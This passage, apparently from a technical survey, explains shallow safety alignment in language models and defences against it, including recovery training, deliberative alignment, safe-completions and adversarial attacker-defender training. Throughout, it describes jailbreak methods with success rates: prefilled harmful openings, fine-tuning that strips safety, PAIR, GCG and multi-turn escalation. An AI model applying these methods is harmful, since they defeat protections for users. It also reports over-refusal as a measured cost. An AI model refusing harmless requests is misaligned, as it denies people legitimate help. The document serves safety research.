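D_KL(π_chat(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k))

where x is the instruction and y_<k stands for the tokens of the harmful answer before position k. The result is zero if the two models give the same probabilities to every possible next token. For both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its next token much as the base model did. Qi and colleagues named this pattern *shallow safety alignment*.

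Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a similar decline in Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later, so some difference remains at later positions. Part of the decline may also be unrelated to safety, because any two models tend to agree more about the next token as the preceding text grows. The chat model's behavior after a harmful opening is more direct evidence. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful content in close to zero cases without intervention, but in 42.1% of cases when Qi and colleagues fixed the first five tokens of a harmful answer and in 57.0% when they fixed 40.

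A simple calculation shows why ordinary tests miss the problem. If an answer that opens with a refusal never turns harmful, then

P(harmful answer) = P(no refusal at the start) × P(harmful continuation | no refusal at the start)

Suppose a model opens with a refusal for 98% of harmful requests, but gives a harmful answer 90% of the time when it opens any other way. Without an attack, it gives harmful answers to 1.8% of these requests (0.02 × 0.90). An attacker who can make it open compliantly gets a harmful answer 90% of the time. If more training of the same kind raised the share of refusals to 99.8%, the rate without an attack would fall to 0.18%, but the attacker's success rate would stay at 90%.

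A small set of words accounts for much of this behaviour. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared a safety-trained Qwen2.5 model with its base version and identified the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most, including "I", "cannot" and "but". Raising the scores of these tokens throughout the answer cut attack success on Qwen2.5-7B from 33.5% to 0.5%, while suppressing them increased it to 41.5%. Doing the same to random tokens made little difference. Even with the 50 tokens suppressed, the model avoided a harmful answer more than half the time, so its safety did not depend on them alone. Constantly raising the score of "cannot" would probably also make the model refuse many harmless requests.

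Shallow alignment also helps explain why later fine-tuning can undo safety training so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 88.9%, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. When they repeated the training with a loss that kept the first five tokens close to their original probabilities, the rate reached only 4.6%. The same loss prevented most of the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data. After training on a dataset of chat summaries, the rate was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the summaries were almost as good. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could use this loss for its customers' training, but someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune without it.

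### Training a model to recover

Standard safety data contain hardly any answers that begin badly and then stop. Qi and colleagues made some by combining a harmful instruction x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They trained the model to give the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with the loss

−log π(r | x, h_≤k)

In half of the cases k was zero, which is ordinary refusal training, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. The training data for Llama-2-7B-Chat combined 256 such combinations with everyday instructions and the model's own original answers to them, so that its other behaviour would stay the same.

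Attack success fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five harmful tokens already in place, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, so its earlier decline was not an unavoidable result of longer text. The training helped less against an attack that optimises the wording of the prompt, which still succeeded on 18.4% of HEx-PHI instructions, down from 36.5%. The model's win rate in a comparison of general answer quality fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, but this comparison does not test whether the model refuses more borderline requests.

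The effect of recovery training also depends on where the harmful text appears. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of further training, then tested it with 25 to 100 tokens of harmful text, either at the start of the answer or partway through an answer that had begun as a refusal. The ranges below run from the shortest harmful text to the longest.

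| Further training | Attack success, harmful text at the start | Attack success, harmful text inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3–84.3% | 76.6–85.8% |
| Recovery from a bad start | 3.8–20.9% | 18.4–34.3% |
| Recovery from the worst of several interruptions | 6.5–21.2% | 2.7–5.9% |

For the training in the last row, Lyu and colleagues searched 32 positions in each refusal for the one where harmful text was most likely to make the model abandon it, then trained the model to return to the refusal from there. The results with ordinary refusals show that a later disruption can make an answer unsafe even after it has opened with a refusal, which the simple calculation above assumed would not happen.

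Because the opening of a reply largely decides the rest, another approach is to train the model to write a better opening. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for attacks spread over several turns, which still defeat models that reliably refuse a single harmful message. The model begins each reply with a short assessment of what the user wants and a decision to comply or refuse. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model if, in the last turn, it decides to refuse in a conversation known to be harmful or to comply in one known to be harmless.

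Averaged over five sets of multi-turn attacks, the share of safe answers rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. On attacks written by people, though, it reached only 58.5% for Llama and 75.2% for Qwen. Over-refusal also rose sharply on XSB, a test made up of harmless prompts that look unsafe, from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen.

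### Why training concentrates on early tokens

Qi and colleagues offered an informal explanation. In supervised fine-tuning the model imitates human answers, and people don't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF the reward depends on answers the model generates. If the model in the example above answers 1,000 harmful prompts, only about 20 answers open without a refusal, and 18 of those are harmful. Once the model opens with a refusal 99.9% of the time, only about one answer in 1,000 is left that training could use to teach it to recover.

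Bach and colleagues attribute the problem to distance from the start of the answer. An early token influences the prediction of every token after it, so many terms of the loss correct the weights that affect it, whereas a late token contributes only its own term. They also argue that the signal weakens as the context gets longer. As evidence that later positions matter, they penalised, at every step, the tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did. This cut the success rate of attacks that dictate the opening of the answer from 47.5% to 0.2%, but it requires running both models at once.

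Distance is unlikely to be the main cause, however. Recovery training uses the same kind of loss up to 100 tokens into the answer, and it changed the model's behaviour with only 256 harmful instructions. This suggests that the model had lacked suitable training examples for the later positions.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a mathematical version of the argument about RLHF. Let Harm(y) be a score from 0 to 1 for a complete answer y, and suppose that training minimises

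λ E[Harm(y)] + D_KL(P_θ ‖ P_base)

where P_θ is the model with weights θ, P_base is the base model, and λ sets how much harm counts relative to the KL penalty. The expected harm after the first t tokens is

h_t = E[Harm(y) | y₁ … y_t]

Training follows the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would alter the average harm fastest. Young shows that this gradient is a sum with one term for each position in the answer:

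∇E[Harm(y)] = Σ_t E[Cov(h_t, ∇ log P_θ(y_t | y_<t))]

The covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. One is the expected harm once the model has chosen its token at position t, and the other is the change in the weights that would make that token more probable. If some of the possible tokens lead to more harm than others, training makes them less probable. If they all lead to the same expected harm, h_t does not vary, the covariance is zero and training learns nothing from that position. The main proposition follows:

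If Harm(y) depends only on y₁ … y_k, the term for every position t > k is zero.

In words, reducing expected harm gives no training signal at any position after the point where the harmfulness of the answer is already settled.

In the worked example, if each answer scores either 0 or 1 for harm, the variance of the score is 0.018 × 0.982, or about 0.0177. The opening accounts for 0.0159 of this, or 90%, and everything after it for 0.0018. Young also proves that the size of a position's gradient is limited by the square root of the variance it accounts for, so later tokens in the example get a weak but nonzero signal. If refusals rise to 99.9% of openings, the variance left to the later tokens falls to 0.00009, so the model learns less about recovering from a harmful opening as it gets better at refusing.

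The proposition assumes that harm depends only on the text of the answer, and that training averages over answers generated by the model itself. The gradient is exactly zero only if the first k tokens also fully determine the harm. Real reward models may not meet this condition. Meta's, for instance, also had to rank pairs of unsafe answers, and later tokens can affect that ranking.

Young also concludes that later probabilities stay close to the base model's, but this requires the stronger assumptions that λ is small and that each position has its own weights. An actual model uses the same weights at every position, so a change that makes refusal more likely at the first token can also affect the fiftieth. The theorem explains why the training signal is concentrated early, but it doesn't prove that RLHF can never make a real model safer at later positions. It also doesn't cover methods that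 train on hidden states, such as circuit breakers.

Young's remedy is to add a penalty for failing to recover from harmful openings that come from outside the model, much as recovery training does. Beyond the point where harm is settled, the best probability of a recovery token, such as the start of an apology, is

P*(recovery) = σ(log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + β)

where p₀ is its probability under the base model and β is the strength of the penalty at that position. If p₀ is 1%, a β of 5 raises the probability to 60%.

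Supervised fine-tuning and DPO need a separate explanation, because they learn from a fixed set of answers. The DPO pairs may include complete harmful answers. But the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training can make a harmful answer very improbable by lowering only the probability of its first token.

Lyu and colleagues explain the rest by what the base model can already do. They assume that after some position t_c it gives the next token of each training answer a probability above 1 − ε. At the start of training, it follows that

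‖∇_θ p_θ(· | x, y_≤t)‖ < C√(2ε) for t > t_c

where C is an upper limit on how strongly the model's raw token scores respond to its weights. Once the first words of a refusal are in place, the base model already predicts the remaining ones, which leaves training little to correct. With small enough training steps and some further limits on the gradients, Lyu and colleagues show that the later probabilities stay close to the base model's throughout.

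The bound is useful only if the base model is nearly certain. It is 0.14C when ε is 0.01, but it rises to C, which is no reduction, when ε is 0.5. Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that they rose sharply after the first few tokens. However, they note that values around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text, and present the measurements as support for a weaker version of their assumption.

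How developers present the data also matters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly preference training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 across three models with standard DPO and 9.0 with a method that trains in stages. The usual training methods thus strongly tend to concentrate their effect on early tokens, but developers can weaken this tendency.

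### Whether training removes harmful computation

A model that has stopped giving harmful answers may have lost the internal mechanism that produced them, or it may only have stopped using it. Lee and colleagues (2024) examined this for DPO in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They first found vectors in its feed-forward layers that make toxic words more probable when active, then used DPO to make the model's text less toxic.

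DPO left the vectors almost unchanged. It made many small changes elsewhere, which together shifted the hidden states away from the region where the vectors become active. A small adjustment to the trained model brought the toxic text back. This is good evidence that DPO can bypass a harmful computation without removing it. The developers of DINM, a method that edits a single layer, drew a similar conclusion about DPO from a probe of a newer model. But Lee and colleagues studied toxic language in a model that had never learned to refuse requests, so their result does not establish what happens in a large chat model.

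A model can also continue a harmful answer even though it has evidently computed what it would need to recognise the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined hidden states far into harmful answers by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A linear classifier could separate harmful answers from harmless ones using the hidden states at that marker, and the separation became clearer as the answers grew longer. The hidden states of the ordinary answer tokens gave a much weaker signal.

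The most direct test of whether training bypasses a harmful computation comes from *mixture-of-experts* models. In these models, the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. One such model, OLMoE, has 64 experts in each layer and uses eight at a time. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all of OLMoE's weights to refuse harmful requests. They recorded which experts the original model had used to process each jailbreak prompt, then forced the fine-tuned model to use the same ones.

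Before fine-tuning, the share of harmless answers under three kinds of jailbreak was 0.47, 0.10 and 0.24. Fine-tuning raised all three to about 1.00, and restoring the original routing lowered them to 0.61, 0.54 and 0.55. Between half and three quarters of the improvement therefore depended on sending the prompts to different experts. The rest remained under the original routing, so fine-tuning had also changed what some of the experts did.

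Liang and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with their own method, which finds the experts that successful jailbreaks activate unusually often. It trains only those experts while the router is frozen, then adjusts the router separately. With their method, harmlessness fell by no more than 0.06 when they restored the original routing. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because its experts had learned to refuse under routing close to the original, while those of the fully fine-tuned model had to work in unfamiliar combinations. In a further check, a white-box attack designed to avoid the retrained experts succeeded 60% of the time against full fine-tuning and 12% of the time against their method.

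Restoring the router also lowered harmlessness by about 0.4 in Mixtral, a larger model with eight experts per layer. But Liang and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning on refusals in one family of architectures, not RLHF, and most of the models in the other experiments described here have no router. Their result therefore cannot show that RLHF in general works by rerouting.

Experiments showed that a fairly small part of a model can hold most of a safety improvement. Restoring the original weights of the retrained experts, about 10–15% of those in each layer, lowered harmlessness from 1.00 to 0.31. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen experts left it at 0.92. Copying only the retrained experts into the original model raised its harmlessness from 0.10 to 0.74.

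## Reinforcement learning from written rules and against trained attackers

What a model learns from reinforcement learning depends on what scores its answers and which prompts it gets. Since 2022, models that apply written rules have taken over much of the scoring from human raters, and some researchers have trained a second model to write attack prompts for the first to answer.

### From human labels to written rules

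Meta gave written guidelines to its annotators but not to its models. The reward model had to infer the guidelines from the annotators' choices between pairs of answers, and Llama 2-Chat from their example answers and the reward model's scores. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) gave the rules directly to a model. First, an assistant criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers according to short written principles, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. Then a model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human harmlessness labels in training the reward model, while people still compared answers for helpfulness.

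The assistant still learned the rules only from examples and scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also trains the model on the content of the rules. OpenAI used this method for o1 and o3, reasoning models that write out a *chain of thought* before they answer.

OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then gives the model safety-related prompts, each with the part of the safety policy that covers that type of request, and records the chain of thought and the answer. A judge, another model with access to the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. Before fine-tuning on the rest, OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts, so the model has to learn to recall the relevant rule and reason from it. Meta's context distillation also removed an instruction before fine-tuning, but OpenAI's examples include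 reasoning that discusses the rules. In the final reinforcement learning stage, the same judge supplies the reward, again with access to the policy. People write the policy but don't write or label any of the answers.

Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes the method as "constitutional AI + chain of thought". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, calls the change important and notes both similarities to Constitutional AI and differences from it. Both stages use the same judge, so if it misreads a rule, the fine-tuning examples and the reward will both teach that misreading.

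OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on jailbreaks from StrongREJECT and on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. It reports that o1 gave fewer harmful answers and also refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) likewise scores unsafe answers and over-refusals separately. In one published example, o1 decoded an encoded request in its chain of thought, recognised the attempt to get round the policy, and refused. Wei and colleagues had found that GPT-4 often answered such requests. However, o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of learning the rules from that of reasoning before answering.

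### Why safe-completions stopped rewarding refusal

Refusal training teaches a model to decide whether to answer each prompt, which works badly when the same information has both harmless and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3. Given two prompts for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material, o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

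An alternative that OpenAI used for GPT-5 judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. It creates training data the same way as deliberative alignment but teaches three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something safer. OpenAI also replaced its policy of refusing any request for advice on wrongdoing with one based on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A model may therefore describe common methods of car theft in general terms, but it should refuse even general information if the user states an intention to cause harm.

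During reinforcement learning, two graders see the prompt and the final answer, but not the chain of thought. One gives a safety score s between 0 and 1, where 0 means a severe or definite violation of the policy. The other gives a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s

An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or, when that would be unsafe, by explaining the refusal clearly and offering useful alternatives. Suppose three answers to a borderline prompt receive these scores:

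| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical detail | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General overview with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

A reward for correct refusals would be highest for the bare refusal if the training data marked the prompt as harmful, and for the full detail if they marked it as harmless. The product is instead highest for the overview, and it still rewards some safe answers more than others.

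Multiplication also differs from the weighted sum in Safe RLHF, where a very helpful answer could make up for its harm when the multiplier was low. Here an answer with s = 0 gets zero reward, however helpful it is. But a milder violation with h = 1 and s = 0.7 would get a reward of 0.7, more than the safe overview, so the method depends on graders that score borderline answers strictly.

Yuan and colleagues tested the change on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the type of safety training. Safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Overall safety stayed about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts, but was slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose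 by more than one point on a four-point scale. Because that scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score, a large part of the gain would be expected from replacing refusals with fuller answers.

The human ratings are better evidence. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. GPT-5 Thinking had a similar advantage over o3 (90% to 85% on safety and 56% to 32% on helpfulness), but those two models also differ in many other ways.

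The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The main test prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so these results are better evidence of how the model handles ambiguous requests than of how it withstands deliberate attacks. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives, but its own method keeps the refusal and is meant to make it more constructive.

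### Grading the reasoning as well

OpenAI's safe-completion graders ignore the chain of thought, yet a model can work out harmful details there and then refuse in its answer. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, grade both. For a harmful prompt, the reward is a sum of four scores, which they weight equally by default:

R = R_reasoning + R_harmless + R_consistent + R_useful

The first score is for assessing the risk explicitly, the second for keeping harmful content out of the reasoning and the answer, the third for agreement between the two, and the fourth for constructive advice. GPT-4o assigns the scores. For most of them, it also receives guidance that another model wrote for that prompt, such as a list of harmful details that might appear. Grading the reasoning may teach the model to write reasoning that satisfies the grader but that it doesn't use to reach its answer.

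Sun and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and three smaller models distilled from it. They used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. With a four-part reward, the 7-billion-weight model's rate of safe responses rose from 48.6% to 100% on requests rewritten by the automated attack PAIR, and from 49.8% to 99.7% on those rewritten by another, PAP. GRPO with a single safe-or-unsafe reward reached 94.6% and 93.0%. The difference between the rewards was much larger on a test of the reasoning itself, where the model scored 77.9% with the four-part reward and 27.3% with the single one. The training prompts came from different collections than the test prompts but also included jailbreaks, and no attacker adapted to the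 model during training.

The near-perfect jailbreak scores came from a version that refused many harmless requests. Across three over-refusal tests, the original 7-billion-weight model refused 4.7% of requests on average, and the safety-trained one refused 47.7%. Sun and colleagues then added harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and rewarded the model for recognising and answering them. This cut over-refusal to 22.3%, while the average share of safe responses on the attack tests fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. One of the three over-refusal tests came from the same collection as the added prompts.

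They also tried to protect the model's general reasoning by training on mathematics, code and other tasks at the same time. Each step produces a safety gradient g_s and a reasoning gradient g_r. If the two conflict, which means that their inner product is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

g̃_s = g_s − min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) g_r / ‖g_r‖²

If g_s is (1, −1) and g_r is (0, 1), the inner product is −1 and the corrected gradient is (1, 0). The safety update then no longer opposes the reasoning update. This prevents a loss of reasoning ability only to first order, that is, for very small steps. In practice, the 7-billion-weight model kept its score on a mathematics test but fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on one of the two coding tests.

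### Training against an attacker

All these methods train on prompts that someone has collected in advance. In adversarial reinforcement learning, an attacker model writes new prompts aimed at the current version of the defended model. Let A be the attacker with weights φ, M the defended model with weights θ, and H(x, y) the harm done by answer y to the original request x. The ideal objective is

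min over θ, max over φ, of E[H(x, y)], where x′ ~ A_φ(x) and y ~ M_θ(x′)

The attacker rewrites the request x as x′, and the defender answers x′. The inner maximum looks for the attacker that does the most harm against the current defender, and the outer minimum looks for the defender that holds up best against such an attacker. With a fixed list of N attack prompts, the objective is only

min over θ of (1/N) Σ E[H(xᵢ, y)], where y ~ M_θ(xᵢ′)

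In this objective, the prompts xᵢ′ stay the same as θ changes. Once the model refuses all of them, further training on them won't improve it, even if it has only learned to recognise a phrase that the prompts share. A trained attacker would stop being rewarded for using that phrase and would have to look for other prompts.

A model could bring H to zero by refusing every request, so training also needs a reward for useful answers or a supply of harmless prompts. In practice, training can't reach the formula's inner maximum, because a real attacker finds only the attacks that its own training leads it to. A defender that resists this attacker may still be vulnerable to a different one.

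### One round of CHASE

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) train a 14-billion-weight attacker, Hermes 4, against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attacker's instructions are to rewrite a harmful request while keeping its meaning. They contain no examples of jailbreaks, so it has to discover what works by trial and error.

A round begins with the attacker writing eight versions of each of about 1,000 requests. Llama answers them, and a judge decides whether it refused (r = 1) or not (r = 0) and how specific (s) and convincing (c) the answer is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A second score, I, measures how far the answer fulfils the original request. The attacker's reward is

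R = (1 − r) × (s + c)/2 × I

If Llama gives an answer with s = 0.8, c = 0.6 and I = 0.9, the reward is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If the attacker gets an equally detailed answer by turning the request into a harmless one, the value of I might be 0.1 and the reward only 0.07. Multiplying by I prevents the attacker from earning a high reward with a prompt that Llama has no reason to refuse. GRPO then updates the attacker, and the researchers keep about 800 successful rewrites.

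Next comes the defender. It trains on those rewrites and about 800 of the original requests, with a reward of

R = 0 if it complies

R = 0.55 + 0.45 Q if it refuses

where Q, from 0 to 1, measures the quality of the refusal and whether it points the user towards something constructive. A curt refusal with Q = 0.2 earns 0.64 and a helpful one with Q = 0.9 earns about 0.96. Unlike safe-completions, this reward never gives credit for a partial answer.

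GRPO alone doesn't get very far here. It compares six answers to the same prompt using

advantage of answer i = (Rᵢ − average R)/(standard deviation of R)

and if Llama complies six times, every reward is zero and there is nothing to compare. At the start, Llama complied with all the rewrites, and after GRPO it refused 48% of them. The researchers therefore generate many answers from this half-trained model, pick the best refusal to each rewrite, and fine-tune on those. Where the model never refuses, another model supplies the refusal. The fine-tuning data also contain refusals of the original requests and ordinary helpful answers from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. In the next round, the attacker trains against the new defender.

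Within a single round, the defender trains on a fixed list. The list differs from a published collection because an attacker built it against that model and a new list replaces it each round.

### What CHASE gained and what it cost

Markasserithodi and colleagues tested the defender on 200 requests, using five kinds of attack that neither model had seen in training. To see whether the attacker mattered, they also trained a defender in the same way on successful prompts from PAIR. The table gives StrongREJECT scores, which measure how specific and convincing a harmful answer is on a scale from 0 to 1. Each figure is an average over two sets of 100 requests.

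| Attack | Original Llama | Trained on PAIR prompts | CHASE, one round | CHASE, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| TAP (branching search) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

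The defender trained on PAIR prompts learned to resist PAIR but very little else. One round of CHASE helped less against PAIR but roughly halved the scores for TAP, AutoDAN and PAP. This is good evidence that the source of the training attacks affects how widely a defence works, although it comes from one model and a comparison with only one other source.

PAIR changes its prompt in response to the defender's refusals, and it remained the hardest attack to stop. After one round, the defender refused only 15% of PAIR's attempts on the first set of requests and 11% on the second, and even after three rounds it refused fewer than half. But when Markasserithodi and colleagues used stored PAIR prompts from the JailbreakBench collection, the attack success rate against the one-round defender was 0%. The two tests used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap, which shows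 how much a test with fixed prompts can miss. Hand-written prompts from the same collection still succeeded 27.8% of the time.

The success rate of CHASE's own attacker against the defender rose over successive rounds from 51% to 62% and then 76%. But the answers it obtained became much less convincing, and its average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.47 to 0.22. Counting only refusals would have made the defence appear to be getting worse.

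The defender refused none of 100 harmless Alpaca prompts, which came from the same source as its harmless training examples. On XSTest, it answered only 44.4% of 250 harmless prompts and 8% of those that mention violence in a safe context, such as a game. Its MT-Bench score for general answer quality fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, mostly in mathematics, science and the humanities. These results are from the first round, and the results for later rounds cover only attacks.

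Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that the refusals occur where they are most useful, because most jailbreaks in circulation use fiction or role play. They acknowledge that the defender reacts to a request's framing rather than the user's intent. Part of the protection therefore probably comes from refusing a whole style of writing. The results of Sun and colleagues suggest that training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would be a partial remedy. Everyday instructions do little to teach a model where to stop refusing, because they seldom sound dangerous.

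### Separate goals and longer conversations

The min-max formula treats the attacker's gain as the defender's loss. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that the two models' goals are different but not exactly opposite. If the defender won whenever the attacker lost, it could win by producing gibberish. The method, AdvGame, gives each model its own reward:

the attacker maximises E[R_A], the defender maximises E[R_D], and R_D is not simply −R_A

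The two models share no weights and train jointly, so each faces an opponent that keeps changing. The aim is an equilibrium in which neither model could increase its reward by changing alone. CHASE instead trains its two models in turn. Its rewards aren't exact opposites either, since the defender also earns more for a better refusal.

CHASE's attacker sends only one message, while real attackers can build up to a harmful request over a conversation. *Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) optimises over the whole conversation. At each turn, a language model generates several guesses about what the user wants. A *critic*, a small trained network attached to a language model, estimates how much reward each guess would bring over the rest of the conversation, and the system favours guesses with high estimates. It then chooses among several possible replies in a similar way.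 A reply earns one point for being safe and another for helping a user whose request is harmless. Training changes only the critics, not the weights of the model that writes the replies.

The main tests used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and a simulated user that worked gradually towards its goal. With the critics, the system withstood 68.1% of attacks based on HarmBench requests and 69.0% of those based on WildJailbreak. GPT-4o withstood 5.0% and 45.0%. In medical conversations, an adversarially trained version of Zephyr withstood slightly more attacks than the system with critics (65.0% against 62.5%), but it completed only 80% of harmless requests, compared with 95%. Adding the same kind of critic to the newer GPT-5.4-mini increased the share of attacks it withstood in medical conversations from 45.9% to 75.5%, and reduced the share of harmless requests it completed only from 99.0% to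 96.2%.

The test requests were new to the critics, but the simulated user was a model instructed to escalate, much as in training, and it did not learn from its failures. These figures therefore measure how well the system handles new topics more than how well it handles new kinds of attacker.

### Learning from the model's own mistakes

In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) train a model to correct harmful text it has already produced. They use no attacker, and their method extends the recovery training of Qi and colleagues, which taught a model to switch from a harmful opening to a refusal. With backtracking, the model marks a harmful passage, gives the number of tokens to delete, and then continues its answer.

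To teach this, the researchers insert harmful passages into good answers and fine-tune the model to issue the command and resume the original text. They then train the model with reinforcement learning on its own answers, which a language model judges. A safe answer earns +1, as does one in which the model deletes a harmful passage and continues well. The reward is −0.2 for a necessary deletion followed by a poor continuation, −0.5 for an unnecessary deletion, and −1 for an uncorrected violation.

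Sel and colleagues tested five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 9 billion weights. The success rate of harmful requests from real conversations fell from 24–28% to 1–2%. Fine-tuning on the deletion examples alone left the rate at 14–17%, and reinforcement learning without the deletion command left it at 22–25%. For an attack that placed harmful text in the middle of an answer, the rate fell from 68–81% to 3–7%, but this attack closely resembles the fine-tuning examples.

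GCG, an attack that optimises the wording of the prompt, is a better test of generalisation because it did not appear in training. Its success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 4.7%, and a version adapted to suppress the deletion command did no better. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, though none of the four measures over-refusal.

The gains depend heavily on the deletion command. When the researchers prevented one trained model from using it, the success rate on ordinary harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%. The harmful words also remain in the model's raw output until a separate program removes them, so the weights alone do not provide the full protection.

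## DINM: editing one layer from one example

RLHF and its successors usually adjust weights throughout a model and learn from thousands of examples. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead tuned one matrix in one layer for a few steps on a single harmful prompt. They named the method Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring (DINM), borrowing the last three words from surgery.

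DINM is based on *knowledge editing*, in which researchers alter a few weights to correct a fact that a model gets wrong. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT use the subject of the fact, such as the name of a city, to locate where to edit. Jailbreak prompts often have no such subject, so DINM needs another way to locate the edit.

### Choosing the layer

The single example contains a harmful question wrapped in a jailbreak, an unsafe answer, a safe answer, and a harmless instruction with its answer. DINM later uses the harmless pair to limit side effects.

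DINM first runs the model on the unsafe answer and on the safe one, and records the hidden states at every layer. It then picks the layer where the two are furthest apart:

ℓ* = the layer ℓ that maximises ‖h_ℓ(unsafe) − h_ℓ(safe)‖

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, and the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. Wang and colleagues call the result the *toxic layer*. In a toy model with three layers and hidden states of only two numbers, the calculation might look like this:

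| Layer | Safe answer | Unsafe answer | Distance | Distance relative to length of safe vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | (6, 8) | (9, 4) | 5.0 | 0.5 |

DINM would edit layer 3, but the vectors there are also much longer, and relative to their length the two answers differ most in layer 1. Vectors also grow from layer to layer in real models. In GPT-2 XL, hidden states grow by about 4.5% per layer, and at that rate a gap of the same relative size would be almost four times as large after layer 32 as after layer 1. A rule based on raw distance therefore tends to choose late layers, while LED, a newer editing method, concentrates on early ones.

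The distance the rule measures reflects how a refusal and a set of instructions differ in tone, vocabulary and subject, as well as in harmfulness. "Toxic layer" is therefore best read as the layer where the model represents the two answers most differently.

### Tuning the layer

The feed-forward part of a layer consists of two steps:

FFN(h) = σ(h W_K) W_V

The first matrix, W_K, and the function σ turn the incoming vector h into a list of activations. Each activation scales one row of the second matrix, W_V, and the layer adds up the scaled rows to get its output. DINM freezes every weight in the model except the chosen layer's W_V. In Llama 2 7B, this matrix holds about 45 million weights, or 0.7% of the model.

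Tuning lowers a loss with two parts:

L_edit = −log P′(y_safe | x)

L_keep = D_KL(P′(· | q) ‖ P(· | q))

L = c L_edit + L_keep

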